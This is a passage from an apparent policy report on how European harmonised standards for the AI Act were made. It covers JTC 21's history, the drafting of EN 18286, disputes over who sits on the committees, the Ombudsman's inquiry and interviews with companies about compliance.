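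The group published the guidelines collectively, so the two institute members' influence on them is not documented. The guidelines called for a fallback plan, under which a system in difficulty might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules or ask a person before continuing. The AI Act likewise states that "backup or fail-safe plans" can help make a system robust. Both resemble functional safety, in which a light curtain stops the blade when the neural network fails. But Bosch and Airbus also had employees in the group, and fail-safe design was standard practice at both companies long before anyone applied it to neural networks, so the idea may not have come from the institute members.

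### The German roadmap and the origin of JTC 21

Germany's standards organisations DIN and DKE published the first edition of their AI standardisation roadmap in November 2020. Wolfgang Wahlster, DFKI's founding director, chaired its steering group, and Fraunhofer IAIS led the group on certification. The roadmap called for a general security standard for AI, a simple check of how critical an application is, and a national programme to develop tests for trustworthy AI.

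Seven months later, CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards. CEN-CENELEC says it based this decision on its own response to the Commission's white paper on AI, a roadmap by its focus group on AI, and the German roadmap, the only national document it lists. This is the strongest documentary evidence of institute influence at this early stage, because institute researchers had helped to lead work on the German roadmap and the organisation that made the decision cites it.

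However, the evidence concerns the creation of a committee and shows little about what the committee later wrote. The German roadmap was one of three bases for creating it, and covered several subjects besides certification. The Commission's white paper had already proposed conformity assessments for high-risk AI in February 2020, nine months before the roadmap appeared. Because the coming law would need harmonised standards, CEN and CENELEC would probably have set up such a committee anyway. The roadmap may have affected the timing and the initial agenda, but confirming this would require the committee's founding papers.

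Citations among these documents can also make support for an idea look broader than it is. IAIS's 2021 assessment catalogue used the roadmap's recommended scores for machine translation as an example. A reader might assume the two texts are independent, but IAIS had a leading role in both.

### French and Dutch contributions, and the Joint Research Centre

In France, the state organised engineering and standardisation as parts of one programme, the "Grand Défi" on trustworthy AI. It funded Confiance.ai and commissioned AFNOR, the French standards body, to prepare a standardisation strategy. AFNOR published the strategy in 2022, after JTC 21 had started work and the Commission had proposed the AI Act, so it could affect the committee's drafts but not its creation. The programme gave engineers at IRT SystemX and CEA-List easy access to the people who represent France in standardisation. This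 access gave them an opportunity to influence the standards, but it would take an accepted French proposal based on their methods to show that they did.

There is less documentary evidence of Dutch influence. TNO helped prepare *AI voor Nederland* (2018), a proposal for a national AI strategy, but this dealt mainly with research, skills and investment. In January 2026, experts from across Europe met in Delft to revise the draft standards on bias and data. The Dutch standards body NEN has its offices there, but the venue is not evidence of who wrote the drafts.

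The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had a more direct way to influence the standards than any of these institutes. It published a comparison of existing AI standards with the proposed Act in 2021 and later helped the Commission follow JTC 21's work. In October 2024, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* set out key characteristics that the Commission's scientists expected of the coming standards. A few months later, JRC staff reviewed the unfinished drafts alongside Commission officials. They were commenting on behalf of the body that decides whether to cite a standard, whereas an institute researcher on a national committee has to persuade colleagues first and then other countries. If a draft changed between 2024 and 2026, the JRC, rather than an applied institute, may have been the reason.

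### The standardisation requests and the missed deadlines

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The drafters therefore had to write standards for requirements that Parliament and the Council were still changing. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then another in August 2025. The Commission amended its request in 2025 to match the final Act.

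JTC 21 could have saved time by developing the standards jointly with ISO and IEC. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee, JTC 21 declined to do so for risk management and trustworthiness because of "the specificities of the European context". It also decided to write its own standard on quality management. These decisions added to the committee's work because it had to write much of the text it could otherwise have adopted.

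In February 2025, JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed them. The Commission says the reviewers found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

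The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for harmonised standards in general. Under it, requirements should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources.

As published, the institutes' best-known assessment methods would not easily meet that checklist. The IAIS catalogue leaves the choice of fairness metric and target to developers, and LNE's certificate covers a company's processes, not its product. A tool such as PyRAT comes closer because anyone with the same network and settings should be able to repeat a proof, although the tool works only for narrow properties. An institute could therefore have extensive expertise in assessing AI but no text that JTC 21 could adopt as it stands.

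### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

ISO and IEC had already published a standard for managing AI in an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and companies were buying certificates for it. The Commission examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's.

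ISO/IEC 42001, like other management standards, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about whether the organisation will achieve its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If the recruitment tool from the earlier example wrongly rejects qualified people, its maker may lose very little, because the rejected applicants are not its customers and will probably never find out. The applicants, however, lose the chance of a job. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, but its purpose is to help an organisation manage AI responsibly in light of its own aims, whereas the Act requires evidence that a particular system meets the law.

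CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. They opened it to comments until 12 February 2026, but do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. This matters to LNE, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A company can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show customers that it is well organised, but the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

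### The accelerated procedure and its critics

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays by postponing the registration of new proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC. This temporarily closed the most direct way for an institute to turn its own method into a separate European AI standard.

Two weeks later, the boards agreed on more drastic measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. Normally, a draft goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment through them, and then a formal vote on the final text.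 Under the new rules, a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

The standards were meant to be ready by the last quarter of 2026. At the time, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies faced legal duties before they had the standards explaining how to comply. CEN-CENELEC noted that the enquiry remained open to all and called the measures exceptional and temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Commission pressed again for the "long-overdue" standards at JTC 21's plenary in November.

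Some of the drafters objected that the shorter procedure was likely to do serious harm to standardisation, according to the law firm CMS. Their concern is understandable because consensus is the main reason anyone accepts a private committee's text as a basis for legal compliance, and a small group that finishes a draft for others to comment on has more control over it than an ordinary working group. If a reviewer finds a mistake during a successful enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard with the mistake in it, and companies may rely on it until a new version appears.

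But a late standard also does harm, because companies, especially small ones, cannot easily work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission was considering its own guidance to fill the gap. If it rejects the finished standards, it can also reconsider writing "common specifications", which would take the technical decisions away from the committee. The critics are probably right that hurrying the committee reduces scrutiny, but the alternative may be a text written by officials with fewer engineers involved.

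The measure may also last longer than its supporters suggested. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes publication directly after a positive enquiry the normal route for all European standards. A formal vote will be needed only if the committee agrees on technical changes after the enquiry.

Restricting the drafting group to active experts favours organisations that can pay staff to attend meetings for years, as publicly funded institutes can. The restriction could still help or hurt the institutes, depending on whether their staff were in the small group.

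### EN 18286 takes the long way

prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, was the first standard to reach the end of the process, but it did not benefit from the shortcut. It went to public enquiry in autumn 2025 and, by the end of January 2026, had fallen short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 1,288 comments, which the project editor had to answer before a five-day meeting in London in March. The draft then needed a formal vote, which closed in June.

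CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission's decision citing it in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026, almost a year and a half after the first deadline for the whole set of AI Act standards. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to conform to the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, although the high-risk rules don't start to apply until December 2027.

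When a draft fails its enquiry, national delegations gain a strong bargaining position, and 1,288 comments give a well-prepared expert many chances to influence the text. But the final version results from so many small agreements that it is harder to credit any one organisation with it.

### Where the other drafts stand

As of July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Many of these do not directly support the Act's requirements. One published standard, for example, describes the competences of professional AI ethicists. The table gives the latest recorded stage of the drafts most closely connected with the high-risk rules. Information on the risk management enquiry comes from CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and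 information on the computer vision tasks enquiry comes from the Cypriot standards body CYS.

| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission in early 2026, before enquiry; in development in July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission around February 2026, before enquiry |
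| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Submission to the Commission planned by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Same as prEN 18283 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | Public enquiry until 6 July 2026 |
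| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | System logging | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; in development in July |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language processing systems | Approved with comments by February 2026; in development in July |
| prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 | Overview of the standards | In development in July 2026 |

The sources differ on how prEN 18229 is divided. In February, ETUC described the two parts shown in the table. The Luxembourg data sheet lists three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight, and does not mention accuracy or robustness. JTC 21 may have divided the draft again since then.

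TR 18347 is an overview meant to help companies navigate the set of standards. According to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*, the overview contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

Several of the drafts that matter most to the institutes are among the furthest from completion. They cover accuracy, robustness and computer vision, subjects on which Fraunhofer, CEA-List and LNE have built tools and run tests. The institutes' methods are more likely to enter the European standards through these drafts than through EN 18286, but whether they will is still open.

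### What EN 18286 requires

A quality management system is a company's set of rules for who does what, how they check it and what they record. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 uses "quality" narrowly, to mean compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A tool that customers love but that breaks the rules on data would be poor quality in this sense. The committee worked through the enquiry comments after October, so the published standard may differ in detail.

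The maker of the recruitment tool would start by listing the legal requirements that apply and setting a strategy for meeting them. Management would set a quality policy, assign responsibilities and make sure the staff are competent. The company would then define the stages of the tool's life, from the first idea to its withdrawal, and plan the design, testing, data management and documentation for each.

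The duties continue after the sale. If the tool contains a language model from another company, the provider has to control that supply chain. It needs a procedure for handling changes to the model, a plan for monitoring the tool in use, and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. It periodically reviews whether the whole system works and corrects what does not. A company that already follows a quality standard under another law, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices, can build these requirements into its existing system.

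The quality management standard, EN 18286, sets no limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups. An annex refers companies to the other harmonised standards for technical matters, and bias has its own draft, prEN 18283. Until that standard is finished, a provider can be presumed to have its quality management in order and still lack an agreed way to measure bias. EN 18286 may well change a lot about how the work is organised, but the measurements that engineers find hardest are still to come, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

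### Risk to rights and risk of injury

The draft of EN 18286 includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Functional safety addresses only risks to health and safety, by reducing the rate of dangerous failures.

Discrimination does not fit this approach well, because it depends on a comparison between people. In the recruitment example, the tool wrongly rejected 160 of the 400 qualified applicants in group A and 112 of the 280 in group B. An engineer who counted wrongful rejections as failures would find 272. Suppose a new version avoids half of these, all in group A. The failure rate falls by 50%, which makes the tool much safer by the measure used for the blade. But it now selects 94% of the qualified applicants in group A and still only 60% in group B, so it is worse by the standard of equal treatment.

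Unlike the blade, which can stop, a recruitment tool also has no obvious safe state. If it rejects everyone, it harms the applicants, and if it accepts everyone, it is useless to the employer. A company can return the decisions to human recruiters, but they have their own biases.

A third difference is who can identify the harm. An engineer can see without asking the operator that a rotating blade might cut off a hand, but carers may notice before the developer does that a question about gaps in a CV puts them at a disadvantage. The draft therefore has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights and estimating the effects on affected persons. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. IEC 61508's calculation of failure rates includes nothing equivalent to this annex.

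The idea that product rules for AI should protect fundamental rights came from the EU's legal tradition and the 2019 guidelines. In adopting it, European law moved away from what the engineering institutes know best, and safety engineers had to catch up. Some institutes have adapted. IAIS, for example, gave fairness its own dimension in its catalogue.

### Machinery after the 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. For the blade with the camera, the Act itself now provides little more than the rule for deciding whether the system is high-risk and provisions on real-world testing, changes to other laws and future reviews.

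The European Union requires the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law, and these must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The blade's manufacturer should therefore still expect a duty to manage quality, but under machinery law.

The change could still affect what the rules protect, because the Commission has to write them as health and safety requirements, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. For example, the camera above the blade might record how often an operator takes a break, which would threaten the operator's privacy but not their physical safety. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the Act, so the Commission cannot ignore such risks, but it has not yet shown how it will address them in a law about machine safety.

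The amendment's preamble also calls for new standards that combine the AI Act with laws on particular products. This would bring more of the work closer to sectoral committees, where safety engineers have decades of experience. It may give the institutes a better chance to contribute than JTC 21's general standards did.

### Comparing the texts

With the history in place, it is possible to compare official texts with what the institutes wrote earlier. Three similarities are worth testing:

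| Official text | Similar institute work | More likely source |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 covers design, development, testing, operation and changes | LNE's process certification covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance | Article 17; ISO 9001 and ISO 13485 |
| prEN 18284 measures whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct | The MLEAP study with LNE examined whether data are complete and representative | Article 10 |
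| The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm | Institute engineers use the same definition in functional safety | Earlier EU product law and ISO/IEC guidance |

LNE published its certification rules in 2021, four years before the draft of EN 18286, so they could have influenced it. But the draft's headings suggest other sources. "Strategy for regulatory compliance" comes almost word for word from Article 17, which the standard is meant to address comprehensively, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. "Quality objectives and planning to achieve them" is a heading in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. "Management responsibility" and "product realization" are chapter titles in ISO 13485. The draft also has annexes that match its clauses with those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. These sources explain most of the draft's structure,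 leaving little that could be attributed to LNE's rules.

The four qualities of data in prEN 18284 closely follow the AI Act, which says that data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The Commission had used nearly the same words in its proposal of April 2021, before MLEAP produced its results. The institute and the standard therefore probably share a source, and the law may have influenced the research as much as the research influenced the law. MLEAP could still have contributed a way to measure completeness, but the general description of the draft does not include one.

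The definition of risk is the AI Act's closest match in wording to IEC 61508, but it is the weakest evidence that institutes influenced the Act. Both texts define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation already contained almost the same sentence, and all these texts go back to joint ISO and IEC guidance on how to write about safety. Lawyers drafting a product law would have used this definition without any advice from an institute. The Act did change the meaning by extending harm to fundamental rights, which functional safety cannot explain.

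Such similarities are weak evidence of influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that LNE's rules influenced EN 18286, and then notices that both cover the same stages of development. This overlap was 95% likely if there was influence, but perhaps 90% likely without it, because almost any text on managing software quality covers these stages. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability from 30% to only 31%. An unusual feature would be much stronger evidence. If the standard contained something that was 20% likely with influence and 1% likely without it, the probability would rise from 30% to about 90%.

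The IAIS catalogue rates six dimensions separately and then weighs the remaining risks. A European standard that used the same sequence would be hard to explain by the law alone, so a match could suggest the catalogue's influence. The contents of the EN 18286 draft include nothing like it. Even a match would need careful interpretation, because German IT security guidance had long included a similar method for rating protection needs. For Fraunhofer IESE, a good marker of influence in the standard on accuracy and robustness would be the combination of three sources of uncertainty used in its wrapper.

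The absence of a match does not prove that an institute had no influence. An institute researcher may have persuaded a committee to delete an unworkable test or to replace a fixed threshold with a better one. Such useful influence may be common in technical committees, but a comparison of finished texts cannot detect it.

Successive drafts and the comments on them would show who proposed a change, what reason they gave and whether the committee accepted it. CEN and CENELEC share these working documents only with the bodies that take part in the work, and the Commission has defended this in its reply to the Ombudsman. Access alone would not reveal which institute an expert works for, since JTC 21's online platform identifies experts only by the national standards body that sent them. A successful proposal from a Fraunhofer engineer could therefore appear only as a contribution from Germany.

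## Participation data and interviews: who writes the standards and who uses them

JTC 21's official lists do not name the experts' employers, so a campaign group searched LinkedIn for them, and the committee sent its own members a questionnaire. The results seem to conflict on whether industry has a majority. For the institutes, such counts matter mainly as evidence of who has the opportunity to influence a draft, because an expert can change one only if he or she attends the meetings or knows someone who does.

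### From a national committee to a European draft

Anyone who wants to work on the standards applies to a national body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and joins its AI committee, usually for a membership fee. These national committees are called mirror committees because they follow JTC 21's work and agree their country's position on it. The national body can then send members to JTC 21's working groups as experts. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the number of experts at more than 1,000 in the mirror committees and more than 300 in JTC 21.

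Suppose a Fraunhofer engineer wants prEN 18281, the draft on evaluating computer vision, to stop testers from counting five frames of the same scene as five independent tests. She would join DIN's mirror committee, ask to be sent to the working group on engineering, and propose a sentence there. In the working group, she would speak for herself and her employer, not for Germany. If the group agreed, the sentence would go into the draft. National bodies would later vote on the whole text, and Germany's vote would depend on the mirror committee's decision. She would therefore have to persuade colleagues in Germany as well as experts from other countries.

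| Participant | Role | Vote on drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in a working group | Proposes and discusses text | No |
| Project editor | Maintains the draft and deals with comments | No |
| Convenor | Leads the working group and judges whether it has reached consensus | No |
| National delegation | Presents the position agreed in its mirror committee | Yes |
| EU-funded groups for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment | Contribute to discussions and comment on drafts | No |
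| Commission officials | Observe and advise on the law | No |

Organisations without a vote can still have considerable power. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards, the EU-funded group for small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an official on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. An institute researcher with time to draft could therefore have more influence on a standard than a dozen members who only read the documents.

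Technical experts were also in short supply. ETUC reported that Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that this shortage was largely responsible for the delays, and the group working on datasets was still asking for contributions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI itself, because its behaviour can vary and depends on data. The institutes have worked on these problems for years, which gave them a good opportunity to contribute.

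### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for members' own profiles and posts that named others, and added a few people from sources such as conference biographies. They counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The report does not assign the other 29 to any of these groups.

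JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched its questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the response rate, and the full results are on a platform that only members and some officials can use.

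| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| Source | LinkedIn and other public material | Members' own answers |
| Number of people | 143 | Not in the Commission's reply |
| Share of the committee | Roughly 50–70%, if it had 200 to 300 members | Not in the Commission's reply |
| Main result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and independents |
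| Consultants | Counted together with companies | May have called themselves independents |
| Applied institutes | No separate category | No separate category in the Commission's summary |

Both results could be correct. Much depends on the consultants, many of whom work alone or in small firms and might reasonably call themselves independent. If they all did, the campaigners' own figures would support the Commission:

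| Treatment of the 143 people | Share outside industry |
|---|---|
| Consultants count as industry; leave out the 29 unassigned people | 32% |
| Consultants count as industry; the 29 count as outside it | 45% |
| Consultants count as independents; leave out the 29 | 53% |
| Consultants count as independents; the 29 count as outside industry | 62% |

A difference in response rates could have the same effect. Suppose a committee of 300 has 165 members, or 55%, from industry. If 40% of them and 60% of the others answer the questionnaire, people from outside industry make up 55% of the replies. Members who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to answer a survey about it.

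LinkedIn is also a biased source, because consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work there, while civil servants gain little from doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias. It could not confirm every person's membership, although several people involved thought the list looked accurate.

Other evidence suggests that industry had a majority, at least in early 2025. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written two months before the questionnaire, officials acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants, though they had no official statistics at the time. The few national committees that publish their members show a similar pattern. Industry makes up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands. Academics and researchers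 make up 18% of the French committee and about a fifth of the British one, where only two of the 89 members come from civil society.

### Where the institutes' staff would appear

A Fraunhofer researcher would probably count as an academic in both surveys, although industry pays for part of Fraunhofer's work. LNE is harder to classify because it sells tests and certificates, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted DEKRA, a German testing company, as industry. If ten of the 23 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted as academics worked for applied institutes, counting them as industry instead would raise industry's share from 55% to 62%.

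The classification of participants also affects how a majority should be interpreted. LNE stands to gain from detailed test requirements, while a university researcher usually does not. Putting both in one category hides a difference in interests that could affect the text of a standard.

The best-documented roles of institute staff are in work close to JTC 21. For example, DFKI's Wolfgang Wahlster and Fraunhofer IAIS played leading roles in the German roadmap. Having such a role does not mean that the person or institute held a seat in JTC 21 itself.

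Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal who else took part, or who those people work for, without prior consent. Since the rule concerns other people, it should not prevent an institute from listing its own staff's committee roles. Such a list would take little effort to publish and would show that the institute was involved. If the institute also published the proposals it had made, outsiders could compare them with the finished standards, though copyright and confidentiality rules might limit how much it could disclose.

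### Large technology companies

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people in JTC 21, including four current Microsoft employees, four from IBM, two from Amazon, at least one from Google and four from Huawei. These five companies supplied about a tenth of the total. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. US corporations supplied nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives, or about 9% of all 143 people.

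These figures do not support the broader claim by Kilian and colleagues that large US technology and consulting companies often make up the majority in standards committees. The balance may differ in individual meetings, and one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings in which no other European was present. Any count is also less certain because consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

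Multinationals' main advantage is that they can join several national bodies. A company with offices in seven countries can apply to seven mirror committees, while a small German firm normally has access only to DIN. An anonymous expert described people from seven delegations who supported similar positions and turned out to have the same manager. Such coordination could make a company's preference look like agreement among countries. Fraunhofer also has partners and offices abroad, but it participates mainly through Germany, and research institutes in different countries have no common employer to coordinate their positions.

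Large companies also have the resources to take on work that others avoid. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position, but can influence the committee's discussion beforehand. In February 2024, JTC 21 held a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath.

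Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, explained that companies with an internal policy have an advantage because drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. They can submit their policy and set the terms of the discussion, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less they have to change. An institute with a published assessment catalogue has a similar advantage, provided its text suits a legal standard.

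Much of the drafting begins even earlier, at ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Company employees edited six of the seven international standards for which Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor, and Microsoft staff edited two of those six. The consumer and trade union groups with a right to take part in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend at ISO and IEC, and following both the European and international work would require far more staff.

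The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best test of whether this presence produced results. An expert active in both the European and the international committee said large US technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use this standard for quality management under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for it. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286, instead.

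If the best-resourced participants could not get their preferred text accepted, an institute's presence on the same committee is even weaker evidence that it influenced the result. The companies may still have gained from delay, which some interviewees suspected suited those who preferred international standards. This account comes largely from anonymous experts in a campaign group's investigation, but the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is public, and committee chair Sebastian Hallensleben said on the record that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

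### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. In July, before receiving a reply, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the information. The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, release working documents and ensure a better balance of interests.

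European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how. She found this hard to reconcile with recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

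The European Commission replied in February 2026 that drafts and minutes should stay confidential. The court had ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people must have free access to them. The Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, because drafts and minutes have no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. By this reasoning, the public has a right to read EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026, but not the 1,288 comments on its draft.

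Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote in April that the court had not decided whether the public interest also required access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally demand of the standards organisations.

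The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that standards need people who know how companies build AI systems and that companies are the main users of the finished texts. The campaigners had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In the Commission's view, these rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

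This is a good reason to let Microsoft's engineers take part, but it does not justify keeping their employer secret. A list of employers would contain no draft text that CEN or CENELEC could sell. A better argument for confidentiality is that experts may speak more freely when nobody can quote them by name, but publishing a list of members and their employers would not reveal what anyone said.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She encouraged the Commission to press those organisations for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision supports the Commission's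 conduct, but it does not settle which of the two membership counts is right or require anyone to publish the experts' employers.

Legislation may have more effect. In October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the EU's standardisation regulation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). One stated aim is to improve the representation of smaller companies (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

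### Interviews with 23 organisations

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that intended to comply with the standards for high-risk AI, in sectors including health care, finance, transport and manufacturing. The organisations had between five and about 4,000 employees, and included the AI developer Mistral and defence companies such as Helsing. The AI Act mostly does not cover defence companies, but the researchers wanted to know whether its standards affected them indirectly.

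The interviewers had a stake in the subject. Robert Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and works with Fraunhofer IAIS on the MISSION KI standard. He is also on the board of the German AI Association. Dominik Ebel also worked at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck worked at the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral and Helsing. These connections probably helped them reach busy companies, but may also have influenced which companies they approached and which complaints they emphasised. CertifAI benefits commercially when companies need help with standards, while industry associations usually want lighter obligations.

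Time was the main concern. Companies expected about six months between the publication of the standards and the start of the high-risk rules, but Kilian and colleagues concluded that companies needed at least twelve. *Making digital regulation work*, a short article about the study, gives a range of six to twelve months for a single standard. Growing start-ups that sold to several high-risk sectors had begun preparing in mid-2023. Younger start-ups struggled to plan without clear dates or detailed guidance.

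The EU has since postponed the rules, which partly solves this problem. Companies whose AI systems have uses listed in Annex III get more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the new start date of 2 December 2027. For any standard the Commission cites after 2 December 2026, they will have less than the twelve months that Kilian and colleagues considered necessary. Makers of regulated products have eight months longer.

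Kilian and colleagues also reported significant annual compliance costs, overlapping rules and unequal access to the committees. Small companies cannot easily spare an engineer for meetings, so they often depend on industry associations to represent them. An applied institute could contribute what it has learned from many small clients, but it would be presenting its own view of their needs unless those clients had asked it to speak for them.

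Buying the standards costs money too. Kilian and colleagues assumed a price of €100 to €300 per document and calculated that all of the roughly 35 planned documents would cost €3,500 to €10,500. This estimate did not come from their interviews. The sum is small for Mistral but noticeable for a firm with five employees, which may have to buy a document to find out whether it applies. The court's 2024 ruling could reduce the cost, but ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 to protect their copyright in standards that the EU uses.

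In-depth interviews are good for discovering problems that a questionnaire might omit, but poor for estimating how common those problems are. Even if the 23 organisations had been a random sample and 12 of them had named the same obstacle, the true share among all such companies could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The sample also included only organisations that planned to comply, so it could not show how many others had abandoned a product or did not know the rules applied to them.

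### Asking companies about the institutes' methods

Kilian and colleagues list Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue and the MISSION KI standard among notable contributions to AI standardisation, alongside work by the EU's expert group and American and German government agencies. This shows that specialists know the catalogue, but not how many companies use it. Even if none of 23 randomly chosen companies used it, up to 12% of all such companies could still be using it, at 95% confidence.

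A survey could provide a useful estimate, but it would have to be large. To measure the share of users to within five percentage points, researchers would need answers from about 385 companies with high-risk systems. Kilian and colleagues estimate that 10% to 20% of AI companies in the EU have such systems. If 15% do, researchers without a list of these companies would need replies from about 2,600 AI companies to reach 385.

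Researchers would learn more by asking a company which risks it examined, which tests it ran and what it changed as a result than by asking whether it used the Fraunhofer catalogue. They could then compare the company's documents with the catalogue. A developer of recruitment software may have read the catalogue without applying it, or applied it without changing the product. Another may use its method without knowing where it came from, because a consultant turned it into a checklist.

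## Comparative studies: research agendas and outputs beside those of frontier labs and alignment groups

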